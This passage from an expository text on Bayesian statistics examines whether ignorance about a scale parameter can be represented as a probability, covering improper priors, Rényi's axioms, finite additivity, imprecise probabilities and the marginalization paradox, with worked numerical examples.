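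The same thing happens with other unknowns, such as the chance θ that a seed sprouts. Suppose a gardener plants ten seeds and one sprouts. Or suppose the gardener plants seeds one at a time, stopping when one sprouts, and the tenth seed is the first to sprout. The likelihood is proportional to θ(1 − θ)⁹ in both cases, but the standard prior that Bernardo gives is proportional to θ^(−1/2)(1 − θ)^(−1/2) for the first plan and θ^(−1)(1 − θ)^(−1/2) for the second. The posterior mean of θ is then 13.6% under the first plan and 9.5% under the second, although nine seeds failed in both cases. This violates the likelihood principle, which holds that data with proportional likelihoods should support the same conclusions about θ.

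Bernardo says that the main criticism of such priors, usually made by subjective Bayesians, is that they depend on the model in this way. He answers that a reference analysis only addresses the question of what would follow if the data dominated, and that this hypothetical question changes with the experiment or the quantity of interest. Like Ritov, he doubts that people can carefully state personal priors for very many unknowns, and adds that a prior chosen for convenience may hide assumptions that dominate the result.

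This reply removes the contradiction, because two hypothetical questions can have different answers. But it gives up what Jaynes wanted to establish, since Bernardo says that such a prior should not be interpreted as a probability distribution and is not a mathematical description of ignorance. A subjectivist can accept all of this and still ask for the analyst's actual opinion about the cube. That opinion is the same whichever weighing comes first, so the final answer doesn't depend on the order.

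The 1/σ prior also depends on the experiment. Suppose an analyst estimates a voltmeter's typical error σ from its individual errors. Changing σ rescales those errors, so the invariance argument gives the log-uniform prior 1/σ, with equal weight on 1 to 10 mV and 10 to 100 mV. If another analyst uses a test bench that displays σ itself, with an additive normal error of 0.1 mV, then σ is a location parameter. The same argument now gives a uniform prior, with ten times as much weight on 10 to 100 mV as on 1 to 10 mV. Calling σ a scale parameter therefore assumes something about how it will be measured. Someone who knows nothing about σ, including how they will measure it, can't use invariance to justify choosing 1/σ.

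## A scale with no upper or lower bound: whether ignorance can be a probability at all

Even when an experiment makes σ a scale parameter, complete ignorance of it is hard to represent as a probability, because no ordinary probability distribution over all the positive numbers stays the same under a change of scale.

### Equal shares for every doubling

The possible values of σ can be divided into doublings: 1 to 2 mm, 2 to 4 mm, 4 to 8 mm and so on without end, and in the other direction 0.5 to 1 mm, 0.25 to 0.5 mm and so on towards zero. If each includes its lower end but not its upper end, every positive number falls in exactly one.

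1. Multiplying all lengths by two turns the range from 1 to 2 mm into the range from 2 to 4 mm. If a change of scale makes no difference to someone's beliefs, they must give both ranges the same probability p. Repeating the step gives p to every doubling.
2. Since σ has some positive value, the probabilities of all the doublings must add up to one.
3. If p is positive, however small, the total is infinite. With p equal to one in a million, two million doublings already add up to two. If p is zero, the total is zero.

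The proof uses only one change of scale, a factor of two, and doesn't depend on 1/σ or any other formula. A weaker requirement, that no doubling be more than 100 times as probable as another, also fails. Some doubling must have a positive probability, so every other one has at least a hundredth of that, and the total is again infinite. An ordinary prior for σ must therefore favour some doublings over others by factors that grow without limit.

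*Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) attributes the conflict to the assumption that the positive numbers are the basic possibilities. It proposes deriving the 1/σ prior from a uniform distribution over some other set, but leaves the derivation to future work. Changing the set would not be enough by itself, because the proof still applies if the new possibilities sort into infinitely many equally probable doublings. Any solution must drop one of the proof's assumptions.

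### Only conditional probabilities

Jeffreys gave up the requirement that the total probability be one. In 1955 the mathematician Alfréd Rényi made this choice rigorous with new axioms for probability. According to *Conditional probability in Rényi spaces* (2019), he needed them to include unbounded measures. A measure assigns weights that add up as lengths do, and its total may be infinite. Rényi's axioms are about the probability of A given B and don't require A to have a probability of its own.

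For the doublings, let B be any finite collection of them, and give each member the same probability. The range from 1 to 2 mm then has probability 1/2 given that σ is between 1 and 4 mm, and 1/3 given that it is between 1 and 8 mm. Rényi requires such statements to fit together. If B₁ lies inside B₂, then

P(A | B₁) = P(A and B₁ | B₂) / P(B₁ | B₂).

Given that the scale lies between 1 and 8 mm, the range from 1 to 2 mm has probability 1/3 and the range from 1 to 4 mm has probability 2/3. The ratio of these probabilities is 1/2, as it should be.

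Taraldsen and Lindqvist (2016), in *Conditional probability and improper priors*, prove that any such family of conditional probabilities comes from a measure that is unique up to a constant factor. To recover the measure, one takes a range as the unit, say 1 to 2 mm. The weight of any other range is its probability divided by that of the unit, both given that σ lies in one of the two. If the range from 2 to 8 mm has probability 2/3 and the unit has probability 1/3, the larger range has weight 2. If ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio always get equal weight, the measure is the 1/σ prior. An improper prior summarizes ordinary conditional probabilities, and its infinite total never enters a calculation. Lindley based his 1965 textbook on Rényi's axioms, partly because students who always had to state the conditioning event B were less likely to forget it.

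Bayes' theorem carries over only if the data can be divided into a list of outcomes, possibly infinite, that each have finite weight. Exact readings of an error meet this condition under the 1/σ prior. But the condition fails if a workshop records only whether a reading was off by more than 1 mm. An error that large is almost certain when σ is very large, and the prior gives very large σ infinite weight, so this outcome has infinite weight too. A smaller error also has infinite weight, because of very small σ. Neither result produces a posterior with a finite total.

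*Improper posteriors are not improper* (2017) accepts such a posterior anyway and interprets it as complete or partial ignorance that remains after the data. For normal errors and one miss, the weights are:

| Typical error σ | Weight before the miss | Weight after the miss |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 mm | infinite | 0.12 |
| 1 to 10 mm | 2.30 | 1.63 |
| 10 to 100 mm | 2.30 | 2.23 |
| above 100 mm | infinite | infinite |

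The miss is strong evidence against small errors but puts no upper limit on σ. Before the miss, the probabilities of the first three ranges given that σ is below 100 mm were undefined, because that condition had infinite weight. After it, these probabilities are 3%, 41% and 56%. This is a believable account of what someone who began with no idea of the scale can learn from one miss.

In *On Probabilistic Parametric Inference* (2008), Podobnik and Živko object that Rényi's 1955 axioms don't determine conditional densities uniquely. The formula for P(A | B₁) divides by the weight of B₁, so it fails when B₁ is an exact reading, such as an error of 0.37 mm, which has zero weight. Taraldsen and Lindqvist fill this gap with a theorem that the posterior is unique except on a set of possible data whose total weight is zero.

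Rényi's theory still doesn't single out 1/σ, because any power of σ gives conditional probabilities that don't depend on the unit. As in Jaynes's derivation, getting 1/σ requires the additional assumption that σ is as likely to be between 1 and 2 mm as between 2 and 4 mm.

The theory also rules out some familiar steps. The joint prior 1/σ for the true temperature and a thermometer's typical error σ gives every range of σ infinite weight, because it covers every possible temperature. So one can't get a prior for σ alone by summing over temperatures, as one could with a proper prior. Taraldsen and Lindqvist warn that statisticians tend to apply the ordinary rules of calculation to improper priors, which can lead to contradictions.

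### Probability without infinite sums

De Finetti kept the total of one and gave up countable additivity, the rule that lets us add up infinitely many probabilities in step 2. His test of coherence considers only finitely many bets at a time. Pelessoni and Vicig (2009) note in *Williams Coherence and Beyond* that, over a full set of events, the test allows exactly the finitely additive probabilities, which add up correctly for any finite number of alternatives. Savage took the same position. *On rereading Savage* (2021) quotes him as saying he knew "of no argument leading to the requirement of countable additivity".

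Under this weaker rule a person can give each doubling probability zero and all the doublings together probability one. The probability of a collection of doublings can be defined as its share of the first n doublings on either side of 1 mm, in the limit as n grows. This limit is zero for any single doubling and 1/2 for every second doubling taken together. If a collection's share never settles, the person has to choose a value, and many choices are consistent. *On rereading Savage* doubts that finite additivity helps, on the grounds that a uniform distribution needs a finite collection, but this construction answers that doubt.

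The idea was controversial from the start. *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity* (2012) reconstructs his dispute with the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. One objection was that any finite number of infinitesimal probabilities has an infinitesimal sum, and no limiting process could bring that sum to one. De Finetti's rule doesn't require such a process, because it applies only to finite sums.

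The prior is still scale-invariant, but few people would recognize the resulting opinion as knowing nothing. About 86 doublings separate the width of an atom from a light-year, and each has probability zero. Someone with this prior would therefore bet at any odds that a ruler's typical error is either smaller than an atom or larger than a light-year. Scale invariance does not determine how they should divide the probability between these two cases.

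Learning from readings is also difficult. The probability that a reading is off by between 1 and 2 mm is zero, because the error would almost certainly be far smaller or far larger. Bayes' theorem then gives zero divided by zero, so the person has to state separately what they would believe after each reading. The prior can't help with this, because it doesn't preserve the relative weights of bounded ranges. *What is the plausibility of probability?* (2015) points out that the standard improper priors become almost indistinguishable as finitely additive probabilities, since nearly all of them have zero density everywhere. It concludes that an improper prior contains more significant information than its finitely additive counterpart.

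Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2026), in *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors and permissible priors*, explain the difference through sequences of proper priors. An improper limit describes the relative weights inside the range, while a finitely additive limit describes how the probability escapes towards the ends. The two limits are independent. If nearly all the probability is spread over ever more distant doublings, the small remainder near 1 mm can be arranged in any proportions without changing the finitely additive limit. So Jeffreys's prior and de Finetti's kind of uniform distribution do not describe the same state of ignorance.

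### When every case disagrees with the average

In 1930, de Finetti found another problem with finitely additive probabilities: they can violate conglomerability when there are infinitely many cases. Conglomerability requires the overall probability of a proposition to lie between its lowest and highest probabilities in the separate cases. For example, if a person will believe something to degree 1/3 whichever case turns out to hold, we expect them to believe it to degree 1/3 now.

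His example, which Pelessoni and Vicig set out for whole numbers, works equally well for doublings. We can number the doublings so that doubling k runs from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ⁺¹ mm, and sort them into groups of three. Group n contains doublings 2n − 1, 4n − 2 and 4n, where n is any whole number, positive, negative or zero.

| Group | Odd-numbered doubling | Even-numbered doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 4 mm | 4 to 8 mm, 16 to 32 mm |
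| 2 | 8 to 16 mm | 64 to 128 mm, 256 to 512 mm |
| 3 | 32 to 64 mm | 1,024 to 2,048 mm, 4,096 to 8,192 mm |

Every doubling belongs to exactly one group. Multiplying all lengths by two swaps the odd-numbered doublings with the even-numbered ones, so the probability that σ is in an odd-numbered doubling must be 1/2. But whichever group the person learns σ is in, three equally probable doublings remain and only one is odd-numbered, so the probability becomes 1/3. If they had sorted the doublings into groups with two odd numbers and one even number, it would always have become 2/3.

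Pelessoni and Vicig think that such beliefs can be natural and that a theory should not exclude them in advance. The beliefs are coherent in de Finetti's sense, although *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) notes that someone who could place infinitely many bets, one for each group, could make a person who holds them lose money for certain. *What is the plausibility of probability?* rejects such beliefs as absurd. It also states that a probability that is conglomerable in every case must be countably additive, so anyone who rejects these beliefs can't escape the proof this way.

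The example is easier to understand with a limit on the range. If we include only doublings 1 to 4,000, the first 1,000 groups are complete and contain 3,000 doublings, a third of them odd-numbered. The other 1,000 doublings are all odd-numbered, and their even-numbered partners lie beyond the limit. The average is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, as it should be. However far away we put the limit, a quarter of the probability belongs to incomplete groups, but with no limit every group is complete. Jaynes accepted infinite sets only as well-behaved limits of finite ones, and by that standard the puzzle comes from passing to the infinite case too early.

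### A starting point without a prior

Podobnik and Živko hold that a probability has to rest on relevant information, so a person without any has no probability to state and is mistaken to look for a prior. They compare two samples of radioactive atoms. In the first, somebody has chosen the isotopes so that their mean lifetimes are spread evenly between 0 and 10 in some unit of time. In the second, only the range is known. A uniform prior describes the first sample correctly, but using it for the second would treat missing knowledge as knowledge.

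They think inference can begin with the first observation. Let L(x, θ) be the likelihood, and let F(x, θ) be the unknown function that describes, up to a constant, what someone should believe about θ after seeing x alone. After a further observation, Bayes' theorem applies in the usual way. Someone who sees x₁ and then x₂ ends with F(x₁, θ)L(x₂, θ), and someone who sees them in the opposite order ends with F(x₂, θ)L(x₁, θ). The order should not matter, so the two must be proportional. It follows that

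F(x₁, θ)/L(x₁, θ) ∝ F(x₂, θ)/L(x₂, θ).

The ratio of F to L is therefore the same function of θ for every observation, apart from a constant factor. This function is the consistency factor π(θ), which they use in place of a prior. Belief after one observation is proportional to π(θ)L(x, θ).

Podobnik and Živko then use symmetry to restrict the factor. Symmetry under a change of unit alone again allows every power of σ, so they consider an unknown centre and an unknown error together, and require the result to agree with the case in which the error is known. This makes the factor for a location parameter constant. Since ln σ is a location parameter for the logarithm of the size of an error, they give it a constant factor too, which is equivalent to a factor of 1/σ for σ.

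That last step relies on changes of power as well as changes of unit. Applying the result about an unknown centre and error to logarithms requires allowing for an unknown spread in the logarithms, and changing that spread raises the errors to a different power. The same combination of units and powers also singles out 1/σ when the powers come from Jeffreys's argument.

If an atom decays after one unit of time, using the factor 1/τ for the mean lifetime τ gives a density of τ⁻²e^(−1/τ) and a 9.5% probability that τ exceeds 10. Jeffreys and Jaynes would get the same numbers, but they would treat 1/τ as a prior. Suppose someone uses this factor to state in advance what they would believe about τ after each possible decay time. Dividing those beliefs by the likelihood gives back 1/τ, up to a constant for each decay time. Any prior that agreed with all of them would have to be proportional to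 1/τ, which no probability distribution over all positive τ can be, so the beliefs don't follow from any such distribution even if the person declines to state a prior.

Podobnik and Živko have only conjectured that their symmetry equation is the sole source of constraints on the factor, and they say that another independent constraint could seriously undermine their approach. They find no unique factor for counts, because a count can't change continuously as a length can. To show the danger of choosing one anyway, they consider many urns in which exactly half the balls are white. Someone starts from a uniform prior for the white fraction in each urn, draws one ball, and reports the shortest interval with 50% probability. The interval runs from 0.71 to 1 after a white ball and from 0 to 0.29 after a red one, so it never contains the true value of 0.5. They would rather make no numerical statement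 until there are enough data.

Other statisticians have found ways to do without a prior. One is to use inferential models, which measure how compatible each parameter value is with the data. *No-prior Bayes reIMagined* (2025) shows that, in problems with enough symmetry, a probability distribution that approximates such a model's output is the posterior from the right Haar measure. When the centre and error are both unknown, this is the posterior from 1/σ. The agreement supports the procedure, but it also shows that one can recommend this posterior without believing that ignorance has a prior.

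### One degree of belief for everything

Norton goes further and argues that ignorance can't be a probability even when the range is bounded. Suppose all we know about a quantity x is that it lies between 0 and 1. We could instead describe it by 1 − x, or by 1 − √(2x − x²). Both new quantities also run from 0 to 1, and applying either formula twice brings back x. Norton concludes that an ignorant person should have the same distribution for x and for each of the new quantities.

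If ignorance means that x, 1 − x and 1 − √(2x − x²) must all have the same probability distribution, a contradiction follows. Whenever x is below 0.2, 1 − x is above 0.8 and 1 − √(2x − x²) is above 0.4, and the reverse also holds. The probability that x is below 0.2 must therefore equal both the probability that x is above 0.8 and the probability that x is above 0.4, so the probability that x lies between 0.4 and 0.8 is zero. Repeating the argument with numbers other than 0.2 gives every part of the range zero probability.

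Jaynes could answer that nobody has to treat such a contrived formula as an equivalent description of the problem. He required invariance only under changes that a person recognizes as making no difference, and someone who measures lengths has a reason to care about units but not about 1 − √(2x − x²). That reason, however, is knowledge about x, so Norton's argument works against ignorance of everything about x, but much less well against ignorance of absolute scale alone.

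His own proposal drops additivity altogether. Let A be the statement that σ is between 1 and 2 mm, and B the statement that it is between 1 and 4 mm. Norton asks for two things:

- An ignorant person believes any statement that could be true or false exactly as much as its negation.
- If one statement implies another, they don't believe the first more than the second.

Since A implies B, belief in A can't exceed belief in B. "Not B" also implies "not A", so belief in "not B" can't exceed belief in "not A". But each statement has the same degree of belief as its negation, so belief in B can't exceed belief in A, and the two must be equal. Extending the argument gives every uncertain statement the same degree, which Norton calls I. The range from 1 to 2 mm has degree I, and so does the range from a thousandth of a millimetre to a kilometre.

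Scale invariance then holds trivially, as does invariance under any other relabelling. But the ignorance value I is, as Norton writes, "resistant to both addition and Bayesian updating". A reading that is off by 1 mm should make a typical error of a kilometre hard to believe, but I can't be updated to reflect this, because multiplying it by a likelihood has no meaning. Norton thinks this state is useful for reasoning about indeterministic physical systems. For measurement, it describes ignorance well but gives no rule for learning from the readings.

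### All priors at once

The remaining option is to stop assigning a single probability to each doubling. In the theory that the statistician Peter Walley published in 1991, a person's opinion about a bet consists of the highest price at which they would buy it and the lowest price at which they would sell it. Pelessoni and Vicig explain that coherent buying prices always correspond to a set of ordinary coherent opinions. For a bet that pays $1 if an event happens, the buying price is the lowest probability of that event in the set, and the selling price is the highest.

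Total ignorance of σ is then the set of all priors. Somebody in this state would pay nothing for a bet that returns $1 if σ is between 1 and 2 mm, and would not sell that bet for less than $1. A change of unit turns each prior into another member of the set, so the set is scale-invariant even though no prior in it is. The doubling proof doesn't apply, and no set of bets at these prices leads to a sure loss. In this sense, complete ignorance of a scale is a coherent state.

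Norton objects that a set of probabilities only imitates ignorance, because swapping every statement with its negation makes an additive probability non-additive. The prices do meet his requirement, since they are zero and one dollar for every uncertain statement and its negation. They also share his proposal's main weakness, which is that nothing can be learned from them.

Suppose a ruler's typical error, σ, is either 1 mm or 10 mm, errors are normal, and every reading is off by exactly 1 mm. Each reading is about 6.1 times as probable if σ is 1 mm, so a person with a single prior would soon be convinced that it is. But however many readings there are, the set of all priors contains some that favour 10 mm strongly enough to outweigh them.

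| Readings | Odds by which the data favour 1 mm | Prior odds on 10 mm that leave it 99% probable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 to 1 | about 600 to 1 |
| 10 | 7 × 10⁷ to 1 | 7 × 10⁹ to 1 |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁷⁸ to 1 | 3 × 10⁸⁰ to 1 |

The set includes priors with all the odds in the last column. We could replace 99% with any other figure strictly between 0 and 100% and still find a prior in the set that leads to it. The probability that σ is 10 mm therefore ranges from 0 to 100% both before and after the readings. Excluding priors that give either value a probability of zero doesn't help, since none of the priors in the table does so. Considering more possible values of σ doesn't help either, because the set would still include every prior that allows only these two.

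Walley's compromise is a near-ignorance set, which has to be large enough to leave the main question open at the start but small enough for data to narrow it. For the voltmeter whose readings have a root-mean-square error of 2 mV, one such set contains a prior for each positive number m. Each prior is flat from zero to m and falls off as 1/σ² above m, with half its weight on each side of m. Changing the unit only replaces one m with another, so this set is also scale-invariant.

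The probability that σ exceeds 3 mV, which would make the meter too poor to use, then has the following ranges.

| Readings | Set of all priors | Near-ignorance set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
| 1 | 0 to 100% | 20 to 100% |
| 2 | 0 to 100% | 17 to 65% |
| 10 | 0 to 100% | 4 to 12% |
| 100 | 0 to 100% | under 0.01% |

The near-ignorance set implies nothing about the meter at first, leaves the decision open after two readings, and settles it after 100. After two readings, the log-uniform prior gives a single figure of 36%, which doesn't show how much depends on the choice of prior. The set shows this dependence, but it is less useful to someone who must decide now.

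A person who uses this set of priors can learn from the readings only because the priors already include some opinions about σ. Every prior gives any particular doubling a probability of at most 29%, so this person would accept 30 cents for a $1 bet that σ is between 1 and 2 mV. A person in total ignorance would refuse. How quickly the person with the set learns also depends on how steeply the priors fall away from m. If the priors rose in proportion to σ below m and fell as 1/σ³ above it, the range after ten readings would be 3 to 19% instead of 4 to 12%. Scale invariance permits both sets, so somebody has to choose between them.

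## Two routes to one answer: the marginalization paradox and sure-loss tests

An analyst who wants a single answer can still put one improper prior on a scale parameter and work out a formal posterior. Dawid, Stone and Zidek (1973) showed that this can give two conflicting answers to the same question, depending on whether the analyst keeps or discards a number that seems irrelevant. They found the conflict in a range of routine statistical problems and wrote that proper priors could not produce it. It became known as the marginalization paradox, after "marginalizing", the statistical term for integrating out an unwanted unknown. At the meeting where the paper was presented, Lindley, whose textbook had treated improper priors as legitimate, said that statisticians should stop using them.

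### The change-point problem

A radioactive source makes a Geiger counter click at an unknown rate η. At some point, someone may have put an identical source beside it, which would double the rate. The only data are three successive waiting times, x₁, x₂ and x₃. The first ζ waiting times have rate η and the rest have rate 2η. The possible values of ζ are 1, 2 and 3, where 3 means no change, and everyone gives them equal probability.

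In the general version, there are n waiting times and the rate changes by a known factor c. Let zᵢ = xᵢ/x₁ be the ratio of each time to the first, and let

Q = (z₁ + … + z_ζ) + c(z_(ζ+1) + … + zₙ).

The likelihood is then c^(n−ζ) ηⁿ exp(−ηx₁Q).

One analyst uses all the data, with a prior on the rate proportional to η^k. Integrating over η gives each ζ a weight proportional to

c^(n−ζ)/Q^(n+k+1).

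The time x₁ cancels because it multiplies the weight of every ζ by the same factor, so this full-data analyst's answer depends only on the ratios.

Another analyst sees only the ratios. A higher η shortens all the waiting times but doesn't affect the distribution of their ratios, so this ratio analyst needs no prior for η. The weights are

c^(n−ζ)/Qⁿ.

The two analysts agree only if k = −1, which is the log-uniform prior. If the three waiting times are equal, Q is 5, 4 or 3 for ζ = 1, 2 or 3, and the probabilities are as follows.

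| Data and prior | Change after first time | Change after second time | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratios only | 31.9% | 31.2% | 36.9% |
| All times, flat in the rate η (k = 0) | 24.1% | 29.4% | 46.5% |
| All times, flat in the mean time 1/η (k = −2) | 40.4% | 31.6% | 28.1% |
| All times, log-uniform (k = −1) | 31.9% | 31.2% | 36.9% |

*Rows may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.*

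The flat prior on η raises the probability of no change because it gives more weight to high rates. With three equal gaps of one second, the estimated rate per source is about 1 click per second if nothing changed, but about 0.6 if two sources produced the last two gaps. A prior that is flat in the mean time gives more weight to low rates, so it lowers the probability of no change.

The disagreement is troubling because the full-data analyst with a flat prior on η gets 46.5% whatever x₁ is. Someone who knows the ratios but not x₁ can therefore predict that they will believe 46.5% once they learn x₁, so it is hard to see why they should believe 36.9% until then. Sorting the doublings into groups of three led to the same kind of conflict, in which every case differed from the average.

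### Do the analysts have different information?

Jaynes replied in *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (1994), a draft chapter of his book, that there is no paradox. In his view, the prior η^k expresses information about η that the ratio analyst ignores or never had, and people with different information should expect to disagree. He also pointed out that x₁ drops out only if the prior is a power of η, and all such priors are improper. With a proper prior proportional to η^a e^(−bη), the full-data analyst's weights are

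c^(n−ζ)/(b + x₁Q)^(n+a+1).

The time x₁ now affects the answer, so nobody would think of discarding it.

Jaynes considered the agreement at k = −1 the most important result of the episode. He argued that if adding an unknown scale with a certain prior doesn't change any conclusion about ζ, that prior contains no information about the scale. He called this "a purely objective definition of complete ignorance", and it doesn't rely on symmetry or entropy. The result applies to any scale parameter in a problem of this form, and it is a better argument for the log-uniform prior than indifference to units is.

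Jaynes's explanation of the disagreement for other priors is less convincing. An exercise in the same chapter describes a third person who has the full-data analyst's prior information about η but does not know x₁. Jaynes says that this person always agrees with the ratio analyst, because prior knowledge of η is irrelevant without x₁. So under a flat prior, the same information about η leads to 36.9% without x₁ and 46.5% with it, even though the second figure is the same whatever the value of x₁.

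Genuine information about η does not have this effect. Suppose the prior on η is exponential with mean 1/b (Jaynes's proper prior with a = 0) and the three waiting times are equal.

| First waiting time | Probability of no change | Probability of a first time at least this long |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01b | 15% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1b | 21% | 98% |
| b | 38% | 50% |
| 10b | 45% | 7.5% |
| 100b | 46% | 0.8% |

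*The last column takes as given that the three times are equal.*

Long waiting times raise the probability of no change and short ones lower it. The average over all possible values of x₁ is exactly 36.9%, the ratio analyst's figure. No proper prior could make the probability rise to 46.5% for every x₁.

In a later note, *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?*, Stone, Dawid and Zidek regret using the word "paradox", which may have encouraged people to assume that someone else could explain the problem away. They prefer "inconsistency". In their example, the unknown is the ratio of the means of two exponential waiting times. They offer to bet repeatedly against anyone who uses a flat prior for the common rate. For each bet, a computer would draw the ratio from an agreed distribution and then simulate the data.

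The same bet works for the Geiger counter. A computer picks ζ at random from 1, 2 and 3, generates three waiting times, and keeps only the cases in which the times are almost equal. There was no change in about 36.9% of those cases, whatever rate η the computer uses. A person who pays 46.5 cents for each bet that returns $1 if there was no change loses nearly 10 cents per bet on average. Jaynes's appeal to different information does not explain why that person should accept these odds.

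Others have tried to remove the contradiction by rejecting the step from "x₁ makes no difference" to "x₁ can be discarded". Wallstrom, in *The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors*, shows that this step cancels an infinite factor from the top and bottom of a fraction. *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017) uses Rényi's theory to reach a similar conclusion. Discarding x₁ is valid only if the ratios can be divided into a list of outcomes that each have finite weight, and here they can't. *Statistics with improper posteriors* (2018) presents the paradox as an example of how Rényi's theory differs from ordinary probability.

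These papers show that the calculations do not contradict each other within a properly stated theory of improper priors. But the full-data analyst's 46.5% is still a legitimate result in Rényi's theory, and the simulated bets still lose money. No single explanation has become standard. In the 2024 blog post *The marginalization or Jeffreys-Lindley paradox*, a doctoral student asks which published resolution is right, and the reply links to two posts about a different paradox.

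### Two kinds of limit

Jaynes and his critics agreed that an improper prior makes sense only as a limit of proper ones. Wallstrom (2007), in *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law*, argues that they disagreed only because they used different kinds of limit.

The exponential prior for the Geiger counter becomes flatter as b shrinks. Suppose the three waiting times are one second each. If we keep them fixed and let b approach zero, x₁ eventually becomes thousands of times as long as b, and the probability of no change approaches 46.5%. Jeffreys and Jaynes justified formal posteriors by limits of this kind, which Wallstrom calls pointwise.

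But an analyst with a smaller b also expects shorter waiting times. The table above gives x₁ as a multiple of b, so it is the same for every b. If the three times are equal, there is always an even chance that x₁ is shorter than b and that the probability of no change is below about 38%. With b equal to one microsecond, the analyst would put the probability of no change at almost exactly 46.5% after waiting times of one second. But beforehand, they would have given a first waiting time of a second or more a probability of only one in a million.

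Stone had proposed a stricter requirement, the probability limit. Let π₁, π₂ and so on be proper priors for an unknown θ, and let π(θ | x) be the proposed limit of their posteriors. For data x, the error in using the limit instead of the posterior from πₙ is

Dₙ(x) = ∫ |πₙ(θ | x) − π(θ | x)| dθ.

A pointwise limit requires Dₙ(x) to approach zero for each fixed x. A probability limit requires the average

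∫ Dₙ(x) mₙ(x) dx

to approach zero, where mₙ(x) is the probability density that someone with the prior πₙ would give to the data x in advance. Someone who really held one of these priors could then expect the limit to be a good approximation for the data they were likely to see.

Wallstrom illustrates the difference with an example of Stone's. A reading x has a normal error with standard deviation 1, and the prior for the true value θ is proportional to e^θ. The formal posterior is then normal, centred on x + 1. We can approximate the improper prior by a normal distribution with mean n and variance n, which gives a posterior mean of

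(x + 1) n/(n + 1).

For n = 100, a reading of 0 gives a posterior mean of 0.99, which is almost x + 1. But a person with this prior expects readings around 100, give or take 10, and a reading of 100 gives a posterior mean of exactly 100. Increasing n makes the formal posterior more accurate at x = 0 but also makes that reading less likely. For readings the person would expect, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on x, which is the probability limit and the posterior that a flat prior would give.

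Wallstrom remarks that nobody would use the prior e^θ in practice, but a flat prior on a rate η has exactly this form when written in terms of θ = ln η. More generally, the prior η^k dη becomes e^((k+1)θ) dθ, which is flat in θ only if k = −1. Every other power of η favours either higher or lower rates without limit, and this is why the full-data analyst goes wrong.

The log-uniform prior does better because the ends of the range matter less as it widens. A log-uniform prior over 200 powers of ten puts only 1% of its weight, in total, within a factor of ten of the ends. A flat prior from zero up to some limit puts 90% of its weight within a factor of ten of that limit. However high the limit, a person with the flat prior therefore expects data mostly from near the edge, where the improper prior is a poor approximation.

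A defender of pointwise limits could answer that the analyst has only one set of data to explain. Jeffreys relies on this in a passage Wallstrom quotes, where he argues that cutting off the prior at the smallest and largest admissible σ hardly changes the result if the observed standard deviation is far from both. This is reasonable for the log-uniform prior, since someone who holds it over a wide range expects such data. For a flat prior, the same defence requires data that its holder would have considered very unlikely. Making the prior proper does not fix this, as the microsecond example showed. Kass and Wasserman similarly argue that when improper priors behave badly, diffuse proper priors are likely to have similar problems.

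Wallstrom finds that probability limits avoid the paradox. If the joint posterior for all the unknowns is a probability limit, so is the posterior for the unknown of interest. For shifts and changes of scale, such limits exist and agree with the usual formal posteriors. Stone's theorem about the right Haar measure uses the same kind of limit and favours 1/σ for an unknown centre and error.

For many problems with several correlated variables, however, the ignorance priors seem to have no probability limit. Wallstrom therefore thinks the paradox remains a serious challenge to objective Bayesians. Jaynes wanted a prior for complete ignorance in every well-defined problem, but Wallstrom's result supports one mainly for the simplest cases.

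### The signal-to-noise ratio

The paradox can return with the 1/σ prior if the location is unknown too. Suppose an engineer takes n readings of a constant voltage μ, with normal errors of unknown standard deviation σ, and wants to know the signal-to-noise ratio θ = μ/σ. Let r be the sum of the readings divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. It does not depend on the unit of voltage, and its distribution depends only on θ.

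With the joint prior 1/σ, the formal posterior for θ is proportional to

e^(−nθ²/2) ∫ ω^(n−2) exp(−ω²/2 + rθω) dω,

where ω runs over all positive numbers. This depends on the readings only through r, so it again seems that an analyst who knows only r should be able to reach the same answer. But the likelihood of r contains ω^(n−1) instead of ω^(n−2), and no prior on θ makes up for the difference.

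Two readings are enough to show this. If they are −1 and 1 mV, r is 0, and matching the formal posterior would require a prior with the same density at θ = 1 as at θ = 0. If they are 0 and 1 mV, r is 1, and the density at θ = 1 would have to be 0.62 times the density at θ = 0, so no single prior can match the formal posterior in both cases.

The joint prior 1/σ² removes the conflict. The extra factor of 1/σ changes ω^(n−2) to ω^(n−1), and an analyst who knows only r then gets the same posterior from a flat prior on θ. *Remarks on Improper "Ignorance" Priors*, a set of lecture slides, points out that this factor corresponds to the change of variables from μ to θ. Since μ = θσ, dμ = σdθ for a given σ, so the prior dμdσ/σ² becomes dθdσ/σ. This prior is flat in the signal-to-noise ratio θ and log-uniform in the error σ.

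Jaynes believed that no prior could produce agreement in this example, and he concluded that merely knowing σ exists is relevant information. But his calculation has two mistakes. The factor he thought prevented agreement depends on r but not on θ, so it cancels when the posterior is normalized. His formula for the posterior under 1/σ also has ω^(n−1) where it should have ω^(n−2).

The corrected calculation is worse for his definition of complete ignorance. The two routes agree only if the prior is 1/σ for a scale on its own and 1/σ² when the question is about μ/σ. Jeffreys rejected 1/σ² because it gives poor results for μ. An engineer who wants to know both the voltage and the signal-to-noise ratio would therefore need two priors for one state of ignorance. Bernardo accepts that his reference priors depend on the question being asked, but Jaynes could not accept this without giving up the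 principle of one prior for one state of knowledge.

This example also shows a limitation of probability limits. The joint prior 1/σ meets Stone's condition even though it produces the paradox for μ/σ. The proper priors that approximate it have to allow a much wider range for μ than for σ, so they put nearly all their weight on voltages that are enormous compared with the measurement error. They give almost no probability to readings such as −1 and 1 mV, which suggest a weak signal. A small average approximation error therefore gives little assurance to an engineer who does have a weak signal.

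### Betting against a formal posterior

Stone and colleagues' offer to bet suggests another way to test an improper prior. *On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility* (Heath and Sudderth, 1976) describes a game with three players. A master of ceremonies picks the true value of an unknown and generates data from it. A bookie sees the data and announces odds on the unknown. A gambler, who has also seen the data, then places a finite number of bets.

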